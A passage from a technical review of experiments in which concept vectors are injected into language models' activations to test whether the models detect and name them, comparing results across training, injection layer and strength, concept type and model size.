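Hahami and colleagues conclude that even a 1B model has what it needs for introspection and that training unlocks it. One of their own controls makes this doubtful. When they trained the 1B model on random vectors instead of concept vectors, its average accuracy reached only 14.9%. That training taught the same question, the same answer format and the same habit of naming a sentence. If the model already had a working detector and lacked only the habit of reporting, random vectors should have unlocked much more of it. (For the two larger models, the main results after noise training are identical to those before it, so only the 1B comparison is informative.)

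They also stress that the 1B model improved at comparing injection strengths, a task it was not trained on. Its average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but chance is 50%, so it went from an oddly low score to roughly chance. The 52.2% comes from a version they also trained to name the concept. The version that was best at finding sentences scored 47.8%. Accuracy in the best settings rose from 49.9% to 100%, so some of the training carried over to this task, though not dependably.

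### What detection training leaves untouched

If training had exposed a general ability to monitor internal states, it should also help with related tasks. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman tested this on Gemma 3 27B in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*. They added the vector at a strength of only 1, and only while the model read the prompt. Some of their 20 sets of answer instructions used arbitrary code words, such as "west" for no injection and "east" for an injection, so a push towards "yes" couldn't have produced all the right answers.

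In this set-up, untrained Gemma reported an injection on 37% of injected trials and 75% of control trials, even when instructed to answer briefly. After training, it made no errors on either kind of trial when tested on 50 concepts it hadn't seen before. It learned this in less than one pass through the training data.

But the model trained only on detection could name only 2.6% of the injected concepts. A second version, which Thompson and colleagues also trained on naming, named 84.6%. Some of its errors were near misses, such as "perspicuity" for "perception". Lederman and Mahowald expect such errors from a mechanism with access to the concept. A model can evidently learn to identify the concept, but training on detection alone doesn't teach it to.

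Neither version got significantly better at thinking about a concept on request while copying out an unrelated sentence. Thompson and colleagues also asked the models about properties of the injected concept, such as where one would find it or what its opposite was, and told them not to name it. With "tulips" injected, the version trained on naming answered that one would find it at "the tulip festival!" In these informal trials, with six concepts per question, the trained models showed no sign of doing better than the original.

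The researchers also asked the models 24 unrelated questions to check for a bias toward answering yes. Smaller LoRA matrices were enough for accurate detection, but models trained with them were generally more likely to answer yes to these questions when a vector was present. This bias was smallest with the largest matrices. High accuracy after training therefore doesn't rule out a crude shortcut without a separate test for one.

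### Learning from examples in the prompt

Another group taught five open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 8B and 32B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B) without changing any weights. The prompt is a conversation in which each user message carries an injection and each prefilled reply gives the right answer. The model has to work out the pattern and answer for a new injection.

To make injection strengths comparable, the researchers found the strongest injection of each concept at each layer that still left each model able to do simple sums. They expressed all other strengths as multiples of it. They then chose the multiple that gave the highest accuracy on each task, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would at a strength fixed in advance.

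There were four tasks. In the first, the model classifies the layer of the injection as early, middle or late. In the second, it classifies the injection's strength as low, medium or high. In the third, it adds two numbers, but doubles the total if it detects a particular emotion, such as anger. In the fourth, it summarises an amendment to the US constitution, or the next amendment if it detects the emotion. The last two tasks also include injections of other concepts, which the model has to ignore.

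| Model | Layer | Strength | Doubling the sum | Next amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Perfect at its best | Almost perfect | Learned | Near or below chance |
| Gemma 4 31B | Second | Near-perfect | Learned | Above the baseline |
| Qwen3 8B | Third | Good but uneven | Almost never doubled | Near or below chance |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Above chance | Lower | Also doubled when it shouldn't | Near or below chance |
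| OLMo 3 7B | Above chance | Lower | Almost never doubled | Near or below chance |

Accuracy generally rose with the number of examples on the first three tasks. On the layer task, every model except Gemma began below chance, largely because with few examples the models put much of their probability on openings such as "Sure" instead of on the three labels. On the amendment task, extra examples barely improved accuracy for any model except Gemma.

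Model family mattered more than size. Qwen3 8B was better at recognising layers and strengths than the much larger OLMo 3.1 32B. But only the two strongest large models could label layers or strengths that weren't in the examples, and Gemma was unreliable on layers and rarely chose "middle". The same two models were the only ones to learn the doubling task. A model that ignores the injection and always adds correctly still gets every trial without the target emotion right, so its overall accuracy on that task can look decent.

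Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so these results are better evidence than fine-tuning results that the model could already use the information. Singh and colleagues tested arbitrary directions in the activations and found that models don't learn every pattern this way. The strength and depth of an injection seem easier for models to access than arbitrary directions.

But a model can learn from examples to sort injections into three groups even if it didn't already represent them as strong or weak, early or late. Gemma's result on the amendment task avoids this problem because Gemma saw only instructions, with no examples to learn from. When the target was anger, it often moved to the next amendment. There is no obvious reason for an anger vector to make a model summarise amendment 13 instead of 12. The vector could still work by making the word "anger" in the instructions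 stand out, as an angry message might, and Gemma did poorly with fear and disgust. Even so, an untrained model used an injected concept as a condition for doing something unrelated to it.

### Revealed or newly built?

Success after training shows that injection leaves a trace that the later layers can learn to use. To report an injection without this training, a model must already be able to turn the trace into an answer. Some models seem to fail mainly at this step, judging by the hidden signals that Kulveit and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and by the effect of the trained bias vector on Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

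When a model is fine-tuned with injections, its training examples contain the signal it is meant to detect. Singh and colleagues therefore leave fine-tuned models out of their tests, since such training may install a mechanism for the task instead of revealing a general capacity. They expect that models could also be trained to tell injections from manipulated prompts.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa looked for the answer inside Gemma 2 9B. They injected vectors at layer 28 and measured the resulting change at the last layer, then fitted a formula of the form

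change at the last layer ≈ Av + b

where *v* is the injected vector, *A* is a matrix and *b* is a constant vector. The formula predicted the direction of the change for new concepts fairly well in the trained model (a cosine similarity of 0.83, where 1 is perfect) and almost as well in the original (0.79). But the two models sent the change in different directions. When the researchers put the original model's predicted change into the trained model, it reported nothing. The trained model's own predicted change did produce a report.

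They conclude that training redirected an existing pathway rather than building a new one. That seems right about the pathway, but the pathway isn't a detector, since any change to the residual stream travels forward through the layers in every transformer. Detection also requires a step that makes very different concepts all push towards "I detect". The evidence suggests that training supplied this step in Gemma 2 9B, building a new detector that uses information the model already carried.

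Singh and colleagues suggest that evidence that a model represents something about its own processing would be stronger if a signal meaning "my processing is abnormal" responded to many kinds of abnormality and the rest of the model used it, for example to become more cautious. The trained detectors do badly on both requirements. They ignore most random vectors, miss concept vectors that point in unfamiliar directions, and don't protect the model from steering. They do better on a third requirement, that the signal should be distinguishable from a crude cue such as vector length.

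Thompson and colleagues take Gemma's rapid progress as support for a latent ability, but this evidence is also inconclusive. Gemma might have learned a new detector just as quickly if concept vectors are easy to tell from ordinary activations. An experimenter could check by training the same model, on the same injections, to report something it has no reason to have represented, such as which of two randomly chosen groups of directions a vector belongs to. If the model learned this equally fast and applied it equally well to new vectors, quick learning would not be evidence that the ability to detect injections existed before training.

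The cleanest way to separate the two explanations would be to train a model to give the report without injecting anything during training. An experimenter could teach DeepSeek-7B the same two answers using evidence in the text, such as an out-of-place word in the prompt, and then test it on injections. This training would remove the habit of refusing and teach the answer format, but it would give the model no practice at recognising an injected vector. If detection rose far above both the false positive rate and the rate of yes answers to unrelated questions under injection, the detector must have existed before this training. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned to check only the text. The preference training that made Ministral 8B and Yi 1.5 9B better at reporting injections comes close to this design. Nobody has reported the same test on a model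 as small as Llama 1B, where the case for a newly built detector is strongest.

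## How injection layer, strength and kind of concept change detection

At one layer and strength, Gemma 3 27B reports an injected thought every time the concept is "garlic" and never when it is "silk". Moving the injection to another layer or doubling its strength can also change the detection rate severalfold. Two sound experiments on the same model can therefore find different detection rates if they use different concepts, layers or strengths.

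### Injection layer

Layer numbers are not directly comparable between models with different numbers of layers. Layer 30 is almost halfway up Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers, but less than a quarter of the way up Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126.

In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, the original version of their study of Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) use labels from "L20" to "L90" for both models. These look like percentages but are almost certainly layer numbers. The gap between a model's reports about itself and its reports about another model was widest at L25 to L35 in Qwen and around L40 to L50 in Llama, and Lederman and Mahowald place the peak in both models at 25% to 35% of the depth. If the labels are layer numbers, the two ranges are 27% to 37% and 32% to 40% of the depth, which roughly fits. If they are percentages,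 Llama's range lies entirely outside the one given. Which reading is right hardly matters for Qwen, which has 94 layers, but if the labels are layer numbers, the Llama experiment stopped at 71% of the depth.

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested the effect of injection depth in models they had trained to detect injections, separately at each of four depths. The table compares their results with those for models without this training from Lindsey, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Lederman and Mahowald's revised paper, and Sridharan's comparison of seven depths.

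| Model | Depth where detection is highest | Depth where naming is highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About 67%, counting only answers with the right name | Same measure |
| Gemma 3 27B | Middle layers (60% for detecting and naming together) | Late layers, if the experimenter supplies the "yes" |
| Qwen3-235B | 32% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24% | 24% |
| Qwen 8B, 14B and 32B | 28%, 55% and 14% | Not measured |
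| Gemma 2 9B, after training | 83% | Not given by depth |
| Llama 3 8B, after training | 67% | Not given by depth |

For the three Qwen models in the fifth row, "detection" means Sridharan's score in the logit test. The 32B model's score peaks 14% of the way up the model, but the peak is barely above zero, so it probably means nothing. Even without it, detection in the untrained models peaks anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds of the way up.

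Lederman and Mahowald contrast their early peaks, which are for detection alone, with Claude's peak at two thirds of the model's depth, for which Lindsey counted only trials where Claude also named the concept. In Qwen3-235B, naming peaks at a much later layer than detection, so Claude's detection alone might also peak before two thirds.

### Why naming can rise while detection falls

A vector added near the end of the model can make the model output the concept's word almost directly, since the vector has few layers left in which to fade. Detecting the injection requires later layers to respond to the vector and turn that response into a "yes".

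In Gemma 3 27B, detection depends heavily on the MLP at layer 45, about 73% of the way up. The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Macar and colleagues injected concepts at layer 37 and then replaced the output of one later MLP at a time with its average output without an injection. Replacing the one at layer 45 had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component that clearly raised detection when they copied its activity from an injected run into an ordinary one. An injection above layer 45 comes too late to affect it, which would explain why detection falls there.

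Naming a concept relies much less on Gemma's "no" features than detecting one does. To measure naming separately, the researchers began Gemma's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought and let it fill in the concept. Holding the "no" features at their ordinary level cut detection by three quarters but reduced naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

In Qwen3-235B, detection and naming also peak at different layers, even without a supplied "yes". Detection peaks at layer 30 and naming at layer 70, although the naming rate counts only trials in which the model first reports an injection. Around layer 70, Qwen is also very likely to say that somebody has injected a thought into another model. Many of its "yes" answers there may therefore be indiscriminate, with the vector supplying the right word afterwards. The common practice of choosing the layer with the highest detect-and-name rate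 would thus select a layer in Qwen where the evidence for detection is among the weakest.

Llama 3.1 405B doesn't show a rise in naming when concepts are injected at later layers, probably because its output is no longer coherent. At the injection strengths needed for detection, its coherence drops sharply at layers 50 to 60, or 40% to 48% of the depth.

Late injections can be detected. After training, Gemma 2 9B detected 100% of injections at 83% of its depth, with only about seven layers left. The late decline in models without this training may therefore depend on which layers contain their existing detection mechanisms, and training can evidently create such mechanisms in later layers.

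Gemma 2 9B went badly wrong only with injection at 25% of the depth, where the trained model claimed to detect something on every trial without an injection. Fonseca Rivera and Africa write that it always claimed detection, but their figure for injected trials is 44%, so the injection must have stopped or garbled many of those claims. Llama 3 8B had no such marked problem at that depth. It detected 35% of injections at both 25% and 50% of the depth, 88% at 67% and 77% at 83%. But in the main experiment, which injected at almost the same depth as the 67% test, it averaged only 43.3% over five training runs. Because results varied that much at nearly the same depth, it is hard to tell how much of the difference between depths is due to depth.

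### The usable range of strengths

The range of injection strengths that a model can detect without garbling its answer differs from model to model. In Gemma 3 27B at layer 37, the detection rate rises from 10.8% at strength 2 to about 39% at strength 4.

Qwen3-235B reports injections at strengths of 3.5 to 6, while Llama 3.1 405B needs strengths of 7 to 10. At strength 11, almost all of Llama's output after a late injection is incoherent.

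A layer can also have no usable range of strengths. In *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, no strength produced a coherent report at layer 84 of Llama.

The lower limit partly reflects how willing a model is to report an injection. Macar and colleagues removed a refusal-related direction from Gemma's activations. At a strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Some part of the original model must already have been responding to injections that had seemed too weak to detect. The altered model also became incoherent at higher strengths, so the whole usable range moved down.

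Training can also raise the upper limit on injection strength. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected vectors for wrong answers into Qwen2.5-32B at a strength of 32, 55% of the untrained model's answers to factual questions were incoherent. The model trained to detect injections stayed fluent, but it gave the injected wrong answer more often than the untrained model did.

### Why detection appears so suddenly

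In trained Gemma 2 9B, detection goes from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. Fonseca Rivera and Africa expected a sharp threshold from the theory of signal detection. Suppose that a model's activations vary from prompt to prompt around an average μ, in a bell-shaped distribution whose spread in every direction is given by a matrix Σ. An injection adds α*v* to them. The best possible detector would compute

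s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ)

where *h*′ stands for the activations after the injection. This score measures how far the activations have moved along *v*, giving less weight to directions in which they vary a lot anyway. An injection raises the score by

d = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

standard deviations. If the detector answers "yes" whenever the score is more than *z* standard deviations above its usual average, the detection rate is Φ(d − z), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*. Doubling the strength doubles *d*, and since most of a bell curve lies near its centre, the detection rate climbs steeply once *d* gets close to *z*.

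The theory predicts the general shape correctly but not the numbers. Fitting it to the rates at strengths of 1 and 2 gives d = 1.4α and z = 1.25. These values predict that the model would detect 29% of injections at a strength of 0.5 and report one on about 10% of trials without an injection, but both observed rates were 0%. The observed threshold is sharper than the formula predicts, which suggests that the trained model does something less linear than comparing a single score with a cutoff.

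The formula does explain why some vectors can be easier to detect than others of the same length. An injected vector stands out more along a direction in which activations rarely vary than along one in which they vary constantly.

### Comparing strengths across studies

Strengths from different studies aren't comparable because the vectors differ in length. Fonseca Rivera used strengths of 40 to 100 on DeepSeek-7B with vectors scaled to length 1. Fonseca Rivera and Africa later used strengths of 0.5 to 16 on the same model with unscaled vectors.

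Two injected vectors of the same length could disturb a model by very different amounts, because experiments also differ in how many layers and tokens they inject at. vgel's strength of 20 applies at each of 22 layers, whereas most other experiments inject at a single layer. Some researchers inject at one token, and others at every token from the middle of the prompt to the end of the answer.

bamdad, in *Same size, different mind*, describes how this can produce a false null result. In tests on Qwen models, the author first chose a strength at which injection influenced the text and left it coherent. That strength turned out to be well below the range where detection appears. The controls looked clean and the transcripts looked sensible, and only a measurement of how much effect the injection was having revealed the problem. The author recommends using the length of the concept vector itself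 to match the strength in the study being reproduced. That helps within one model, but models also differ in the length of the residual stream to which the vector is added. The researchers who taught models through examples in the prompt used a better unit, the strongest injection that still leaves the model able to do simple sums.

Raw concept vectors are larger at later layers, so the same strength multiplier makes a much larger change at a late layer than at an early one. Detection may therefore peak at one layer partly because the chosen multiplier suits that layer. To separate the effects of layer and strength, an experimenter would have to find the best strength at each layer and compare the layers at those strengths.

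### Which concepts Gemma 3 27B detects

Macar and colleagues have the most detailed results by concept, covering 500 concepts in 20 categories. Gemma detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. Its detection rate was 97% for "Trees" and 0% for "Monuments". The ranking of concepts stayed much the same when the researchers changed the trial number in the prompt (average rank correlation 0.88), so the differences aren't mainly due to random sampling.

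The researchers split the concepts into 242 that Gemma detected at least 32% of the time and 258 that it detected less often. They tried many cutoffs and chose 32% because it let a simple classifier best separate the two groups by their vectors. On concepts held out from fitting, the classifier was right 75.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is probably slightly too high because of how they chose the cutoff.

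A linear formula applied to the whole vector predicts 44.4% of the variation in detection rates between concepts. A concept's position along a single direction, from the average undetected vector to the average detected one, predicts 30.9% by itself. Features in the layers after the injection predict 62.4%, so later processing adds information that a linear formula can't get from the vector.

The direction seems to be related to plain factual content. Under the logit lens, one end promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge", and the other promotes "confused" and "ambiguous". Ordinary prompts about code, science or concrete objects fall towards the detected end, while prompts about abstract ideas, self-correction or a language model's identity fall towards the undetected end.

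The researchers also tested whether the direction affects detection or is only correlated with it. When they took well-detected vectors and replaced only the component along this direction with one from a poorly detected concept, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they instead kept that component and replaced the rest of the vector, detection fell to 44.4%, so both parts affect detection.

Vector length hardly affects detection. Among the 500 concepts, longer vectors were very slightly less detectable (a rank correlation of −0.15), but the correlation became positive after the researchers corrected for position along the main direction.

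### Does it help if the vector readily produces the word?

If detection were only a side effect of a push to say "bread", the vectors that most strongly promote their own word should be the easiest to detect. Macar and colleagues measured this with

verbalizability = max over t of v · W[t]

Here *t* ranges over the single-token spellings of the concept's name, such as "bread" and "Bread", and W[t] is the vector that the model uses in its last step to compute the logit of *t*. The result is the largest logit that any of these spellings would get if the concept vector were fed directly into that step.

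Concepts whose vectors readily produce their word tend to be easier to detect, but there are many exceptions. The rank correlation between this verbalizability and the detection rate is only 0.367. Verbalizability has a stronger rank correlation, 0.605, with a concept's position along the main direction, and the correlation between that position and detection is 0.607.

The link probably isn't causal, because detection didn't increase when the researchers rotated poorly detected vectors towards the nearest output vector. This is good evidence that Gemma's "yes" answers don't come simply from a readiness to say the word.

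Another possibility is that Gemma fails to detect concepts that suit the conversation. With "irony" injected, it denied noticing anything and compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke. With "mirrors", it mentioned the limits of self-perception. Both remarks fit a conversation about whether a language model can observe its own thoughts, while garlic would be out of place there. This explanation is consistent with prompts about a model's identity lying at the undetected end of the main direction, but it doesn't explain why Gemma also misses silk and pillows. An experimenter could test it by asking the same question in a conversation about cooking. If fit with the context matters, Gemma should become worse at detecting garlic.

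### Concrete and abstract concepts in other models

Macar and colleagues describe the concepts Gemma detects best as concrete, sensory and distinctive. Lindsey tested Claude Opus 4.1 with 50 vectors from each of several word categories and found nearly the opposite, with the model doing best on abstract nouns. He counted a trial as a success only if Claude both said it detected a concept and named it correctly, so Claude may have been better at detecting abstract concepts, at naming them, or both.

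Lederman and Mahowald's findings about concreteness and frequency concern the models' wrong guesses. They show that Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B favour concrete words by default, but not that the models detect concrete concepts better.

The same data weakly suggest that Qwen is not much better at detecting concrete concepts than abstract ones. In trials where Qwen reported an injection and then guessed a wrong word other than "apple", the injected words had an average concreteness of 3.70 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.76 for the whole list. If Qwen were much better at detecting concrete concepts, the injected words in these trials should have been more concrete than the list average. However, these trials are a selected group, since they exclude every trial in which Qwen named the concept correctly or guessed "apple".

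The lists of best-detected concepts are more direct evidence, and abstract words are common in both. Qwen's top ten includes "effect", "statement", "situation" and "reaction". Llama's includes "personality", "privilege", "coincidence" and "success", but also the concrete word "forest". The lists share no words, but two random sets of ten from 821 usually wouldn't either. Both lists pool all the tested layers, including those where the models' "yes" answers are unreliable, so they may partly reflect which vectors make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question.

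Sridharan's results for Qwen 8B lean the other way. "Satellites", "oceans", "snow" and "aquariums" had the highest scores, and "secrecy", "youths", "monoliths" and "dynasties" had the lowest. But his score subtracts the shift on factual questions, which can hide a large response to the detection question. Injecting "secrecy" moved the answer to the detection question 6.3 logits towards yes, but it scored lowest because it moved the answers to the factual questions by 9.2.

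| Model | What the study measured | Concepts that did best |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Detection and naming together | Abstract nouns |
| Gemma 3 27B | Detection | Concrete and sensory words |
| Qwen3-235B | Detection | Mostly abstract or general words |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Detection | Mostly abstract words |
| Qwen 8B | Shift on the detection question minus shift on facts | Mostly concrete nouns |
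| Gemma 2 9B, after training | Detection | Little difference between categories |

No category of concept is consistently easier to detect across these models. After training on a broad mixture of concepts, Gemma 2 9B detected between 87% and 95% of injected concepts in every category, which suggests that abstract concepts aren't inherently harder or easier to detect.

### Emotions

Emotional concepts don't have a clear advantage either. Lindsey had the impression that Claude was especially good at noticing abstract concepts with some emotional charge, but he based this on examples he chose by hand.

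In Gemma 3 27B, Macar and colleagues removed the main direction from the well-detected vectors and looked for the largest remaining differences. One of these ran from emotions, such as guilt and loneliness, to professions, such as surgeons and electricians. Pushing Gemma's activations either way along it triggered reports of an injected thought, so the model can detect a push toward professions as well as one toward emotions. Results for one emotion also don't necessarily hold for others, since Gemma 4 31B responded much better to anger than to fear or disgust.

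### Short lists of concepts

Because detection rates differ between concepts, an experiment that tests only a few can give misleading results. If Llama 3.1 405B's detection rates varied as Gemma's do, there would be about a 27% chance that two concepts picked at random would both be in the poorly detected group, and about a 1.6% chance that the model would never detect either one. An unlucky choice of two concepts could therefore easily produce a low score, but it is unlikely to explain why there were no successes at layer 84.

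## Whether detection is gradual or absent below some model size

Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its Claude models, so only results from open models can show whether detection grows gradually with size or is absent below some size. The table lists the main results from smallest model to largest. It excludes models trained specifically to detect injections, because such training can produce the ability even at 1 billion parameters.

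| Model | Measure | Result | Did it survive controls? | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Finding the injected sentence among ten | 15.4% at best (chance 10%) | Little to explain | Hahami and colleagues |
| Qwen 1.7B | Logit shift beyond the shift on factual questions | +4.14 | Unclear, since lost confidence might explain it | Sridharan |
| Gemma 4 2B | Comparing two injection strengths | About 85% (chance 50%) | Yes for yes-bias, untested for general oddness | Hahami and colleagues |
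| Llama 3B | Finding the injected sentence among five | About 65% (chance 20%) | Yes for yes-bias, untested for general oddness | Hahami and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral 7B | Yes/no report of a disturbance | Chance | Nothing to explain, but near-constant answers could hide a signal | *OWMI* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Logit shift towards "yes" | Same as on unrelated questions | No | Hahami and colleagues |
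| Qwen2.5-14B | Finding the injected sentence among five | About 90% (chance 20%) | Partly, since it also picks sentences with typos | Readers of Godet's post |
| Mistral 22B | Logit shift towards "yes" | Same pattern as on an arithmetic question | No | Godet |
| Gemma 3 27B | Detection in free answers | About 39%, no false positives | Yes for yes-bias, no for odd prompts | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* and others |
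| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Average probability of "yes" | 0.3% or 39.9%, depending on the prompt | Mostly | Kulveit and colleagues |
| OLMo 3.1 32B after DPO | Detection rate minus false positive rate | +9.8 points | Yes for false positives | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Reporting any kind of tampering | 78%, against 34% with none | No for telling injections from odd prompts | Singh and colleagues |
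| Llama 3.3 70B | Balanced accuracy (chance 50%) | 75% or 38%, depending on the prompt | Only with some prompts | Kulveit and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Balanced accuracy (chance 50%) | 55% on the plain prompt, 96.6% on the best | Only with some prompts | Kulveit and colleagues |
| Qwen3-235B | Detection in free answers | 53.9% at the best layer | Yes at some layers and strengths | Lederman and Mahowald |
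| Llama 3.1 405B | Detection in free answers | 31.7% at the best layer | Yes for plain questions | Lederman and Mahowald |

The results column can't be read as a curve of detection against model size, because the rows use different measures. For example, a score of 85% on a choice between two sentences isn't directly comparable to detecting 39% of injections in free answers.

Gemma 3 27B is the smallest open model whose ordinary answers hold up well when checked for a bias toward saying yes. The 22-billion-parameter Mistral model that Godet tested is the largest that clearly fails such a check. These results don't establish that the ability appears between 22 and 27 billion parameters, because the models come from different companies and went through different tests, and because OLMo does much worse than Gemma despite being larger.

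### How a gradual signal can look like a threshold

Suppose injecting a concept raises the yes/no logit difference by 3 in each of two models. If the first model started at −8, its probability of answering yes rises from 0.03% to 0.7%, and an experimenter who samples 50 answers will probably see no yeses. If the second started at −2, its probability rises from 12% to 73%. The experimenter would report detection only in the second model, even though the injection shifted the logit difference by the same amount in both.

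The same arithmetic can turn steady growth into a jump. In the invented example below, every model starts at −8 logits, and each doubling in size adds 2 logits to the injection's effect.

| Invented model | Shift towards "yes" | Chance of "yes" | Answer at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1 | 0.09% | No |
| 2B | 3 | 0.7% | No |
| 4B | 5 | 5% | No |
| 8B | 7 | 27% | No |
| 16B | 9 | 73% | Yes |
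| 32B | 11 | 95% | Yes |

At temperature 0, the ability to detect injected concepts seems to appear abruptly between 8B and 16B parameters. Sampling at temperature 1 makes the change less abrupt, but the two smallest models still seem unable to detect them.

Real models don't even start from the same place. Sridharan measured the starting logit difference on the detection question in three Qwen models and got −15.5 for the 8B, −25.1 for the 14B and −2.4 for the 32B. Injecting "secrecy" moved the 8B model 6.3 logits towards yes, which would leave its chance of a yes at about 0.01%. The average injection moved the 32B model only 0.72 logits, yet that roughly doubled its chance, to 16%. An experimenter counting answers would see the first signs of the ability at 32B, where the shift was much smaller. (Neither shift is evidence of detection, because the same injections moved the answers to factual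 questions further.)

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes a similar argument about model abilities in general. Other researchers had reported abilities that were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones, and the paper argues that the scoring often created the jump. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, it gets a five-token answer entirely right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, *p*⁵ rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump became a smooth curve. With more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero scored slightly above it.

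To succeed in Lindsey's test, a model must say that it detects an injected concept and then name it correctly, so the score is a product of two probabilities. The test also has only 50 trials per setting, too few to distinguish a 1% success rate from zero.

Later work found thresholds that the choice of metric does not explain. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks, even with continuous metrics, models stay at chance until their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, falls below a certain level. Snell and colleagues found in the same year that fine-tuning on a task makes the jump in performance appear in less capable models, which resembles what happened when Hahami and colleagues trained Llama 1B. To show that injected-concept detection has such a threshold, an experimenter would need a continuous measure that stays flat below it.

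Individual concepts can also have size thresholds that don't show up in the average. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes Gemma's detection rates across concepts as roughly bimodal, with clusters near 0% and above 90% and a median of 30%. If larger models carried a stronger signal, concepts might go one by one from never being detected to nearly always being detected. Detection of a concept such as garlic would then appear suddenly at some model size, while the average over 500 concepts rose smoothly.

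### Three curves from the same Llama models

Hahami and colleagues report three sets of scores for how well the same untrained Llama models find the injected sentence, and each set suggests a different conclusion about the effect of model size.

| Score | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best setting, five sentences (chance 20%) | 20% or less | About 65% | About 88% |
| Best setting, ten sentences (chance 10%) | 15.4% | 100% | 100% |
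| Average over settings, ten sentences (chance 10%) | 9.6% | 14.4% | 16.8% |

In the middle row, detection seems to appear at a threshold between 1 and 3 billion parameters. In the bottom row, it seems to grow slowly from nothing as models get larger, and the top row is somewhere in between. The 3B model does better with ten sentences than with five, which is odd, and the paper doesn't explain it. Part of the reason may be that the two results come from different evaluations, one with 1,000 concept vectors and the other with 50 held-out concepts.

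The averages are low because most combinations of layer and strength don't work. Llama 3B would average about 14.5% if it were perfect at two of 40 settings and guessed at the rest. A model's best score therefore shows whether it can do the task at any setting, while its average mostly shows how many settings work. Both could increase with model size, but not necessarily together.

Even the 1B model's failure may partly result from the scoring, which counts only the sentence number with the highest logit. If Llama 1B favours "1" by 4 logits and an injection adds 1 logit to the correct number, the model will still answer "1" every time and score exactly 10%, even though the injection makes the correct number more likely.

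Its results on comparing strengths hint at something like this. A model that always gives the same number scores exactly 50%, and Llama 1B's best score was 49.9%. With random guessing, the best of many settings should have come out a little above 50% by luck. (Its average of 30% remains unexplained.)

The researchers could cancel out any fixed preference for "1" or "2" using the logits they already extract. They could take the logit for "1" minus the logit for "2" when the stronger injection is in sentence 1, and subtract the same difference when it is in sentence 2. If the result were reliably above zero, Llama 1B would have a weak form of the ability that the current score misses. If it were zero at every layer and injection strength, that would be much better evidence that the ability is absent than the current score provides.

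### Candidates for a weaker form

If small models have a weaker form of detection, it should show up in some simpler measure and grow with model size. Researchers have proposed four such measures.

A raw shift towards "yes" appears in models of only 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, but Godet found the same shift on an unrelated question. The smallest model with a clearly larger shift on the detection question is Qwen 1.7B. As the table notes, lost confidence might explain that result. A bigger problem with treating it as an early form of detection is that an ability larger models have should not fade as models grow. The two highest scores that Sridharan singles out belong to Qwen 1.7B and Llama 3B, and one of the lowest belongs to Qwen 32B.

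A recoverable trace of the injection is harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is the smallest untrained model with good evidence that its own output can reveal the concept after the injection has ended. In smaller models, researchers have used outside classifiers, which can at least detect that something happened. In *OWMI*, a classifier separated disturbed runs of Mistral 7B from sham runs without error at layer 31, the last layer before the model writes its answer. The model's answers didn't reflect this information, even though it was still present just before the output.

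Every transformer carries a change in the residual stream forward, so a good enough classifier would probably find a trace of an injected concept in a model of any size. If so, this test can't show the size at which detection begins. Measuring detection from the model's own output avoids this problem, but by that measure detection didn't increase with size across the three models that Kulveit and colleagues tested. The 32B model's output contained more information about the concept than the output of either larger model, and for most prompts Llama 3.3 70B's output contained less than 0.6 bits.

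Comparing injection strengths is the best candidate so far for an ability that improves gradually with model size. Hahami and colleagues report that Gemma 4 2B got about 85% right at its best setting, the 4B about 90% and the 26B about 95%. These figures are for vectors built from contrasting sentences on abstract subjects, such as cooperation and competition. Accuracy rises steadily, but only by about 10 points over a thirteenfold increase in size, and the scores are getting close to 100%. The 26B model also uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, so if computation per token matters more than total size, the 4B and 26B models should count as nearly the same size.

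The strongest objection is that the models may only be comparing how odd the two sentences look. If so, the Gemma result would show only that the models get gradually better at judging how disturbed a sentence is, and that ability may or may not develop into detection in Lindsey's sense.

Of the detection tasks, finding the injected sentence works in the smallest models, starting at around 1 billion parameters in Godet's tests. In a comment on *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, Godet calls it an emergent phenomenon that scales with model size, which suggests that the ability appears suddenly and then grows gradually. The size at which it appears is uncertain. Llama 1B stayed at chance in tests by Hahami and colleagues, so models of about the same size can succeed or fail at the task.

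### Do small models show only disturbance?

The opposite view is that a small model never detects an injected concept, and that injection disrupts its computation and changes its answer as a side effect. Llama 3.1 8B's yes answers fit this view very well, since they shifted by the same amount whatever the question.

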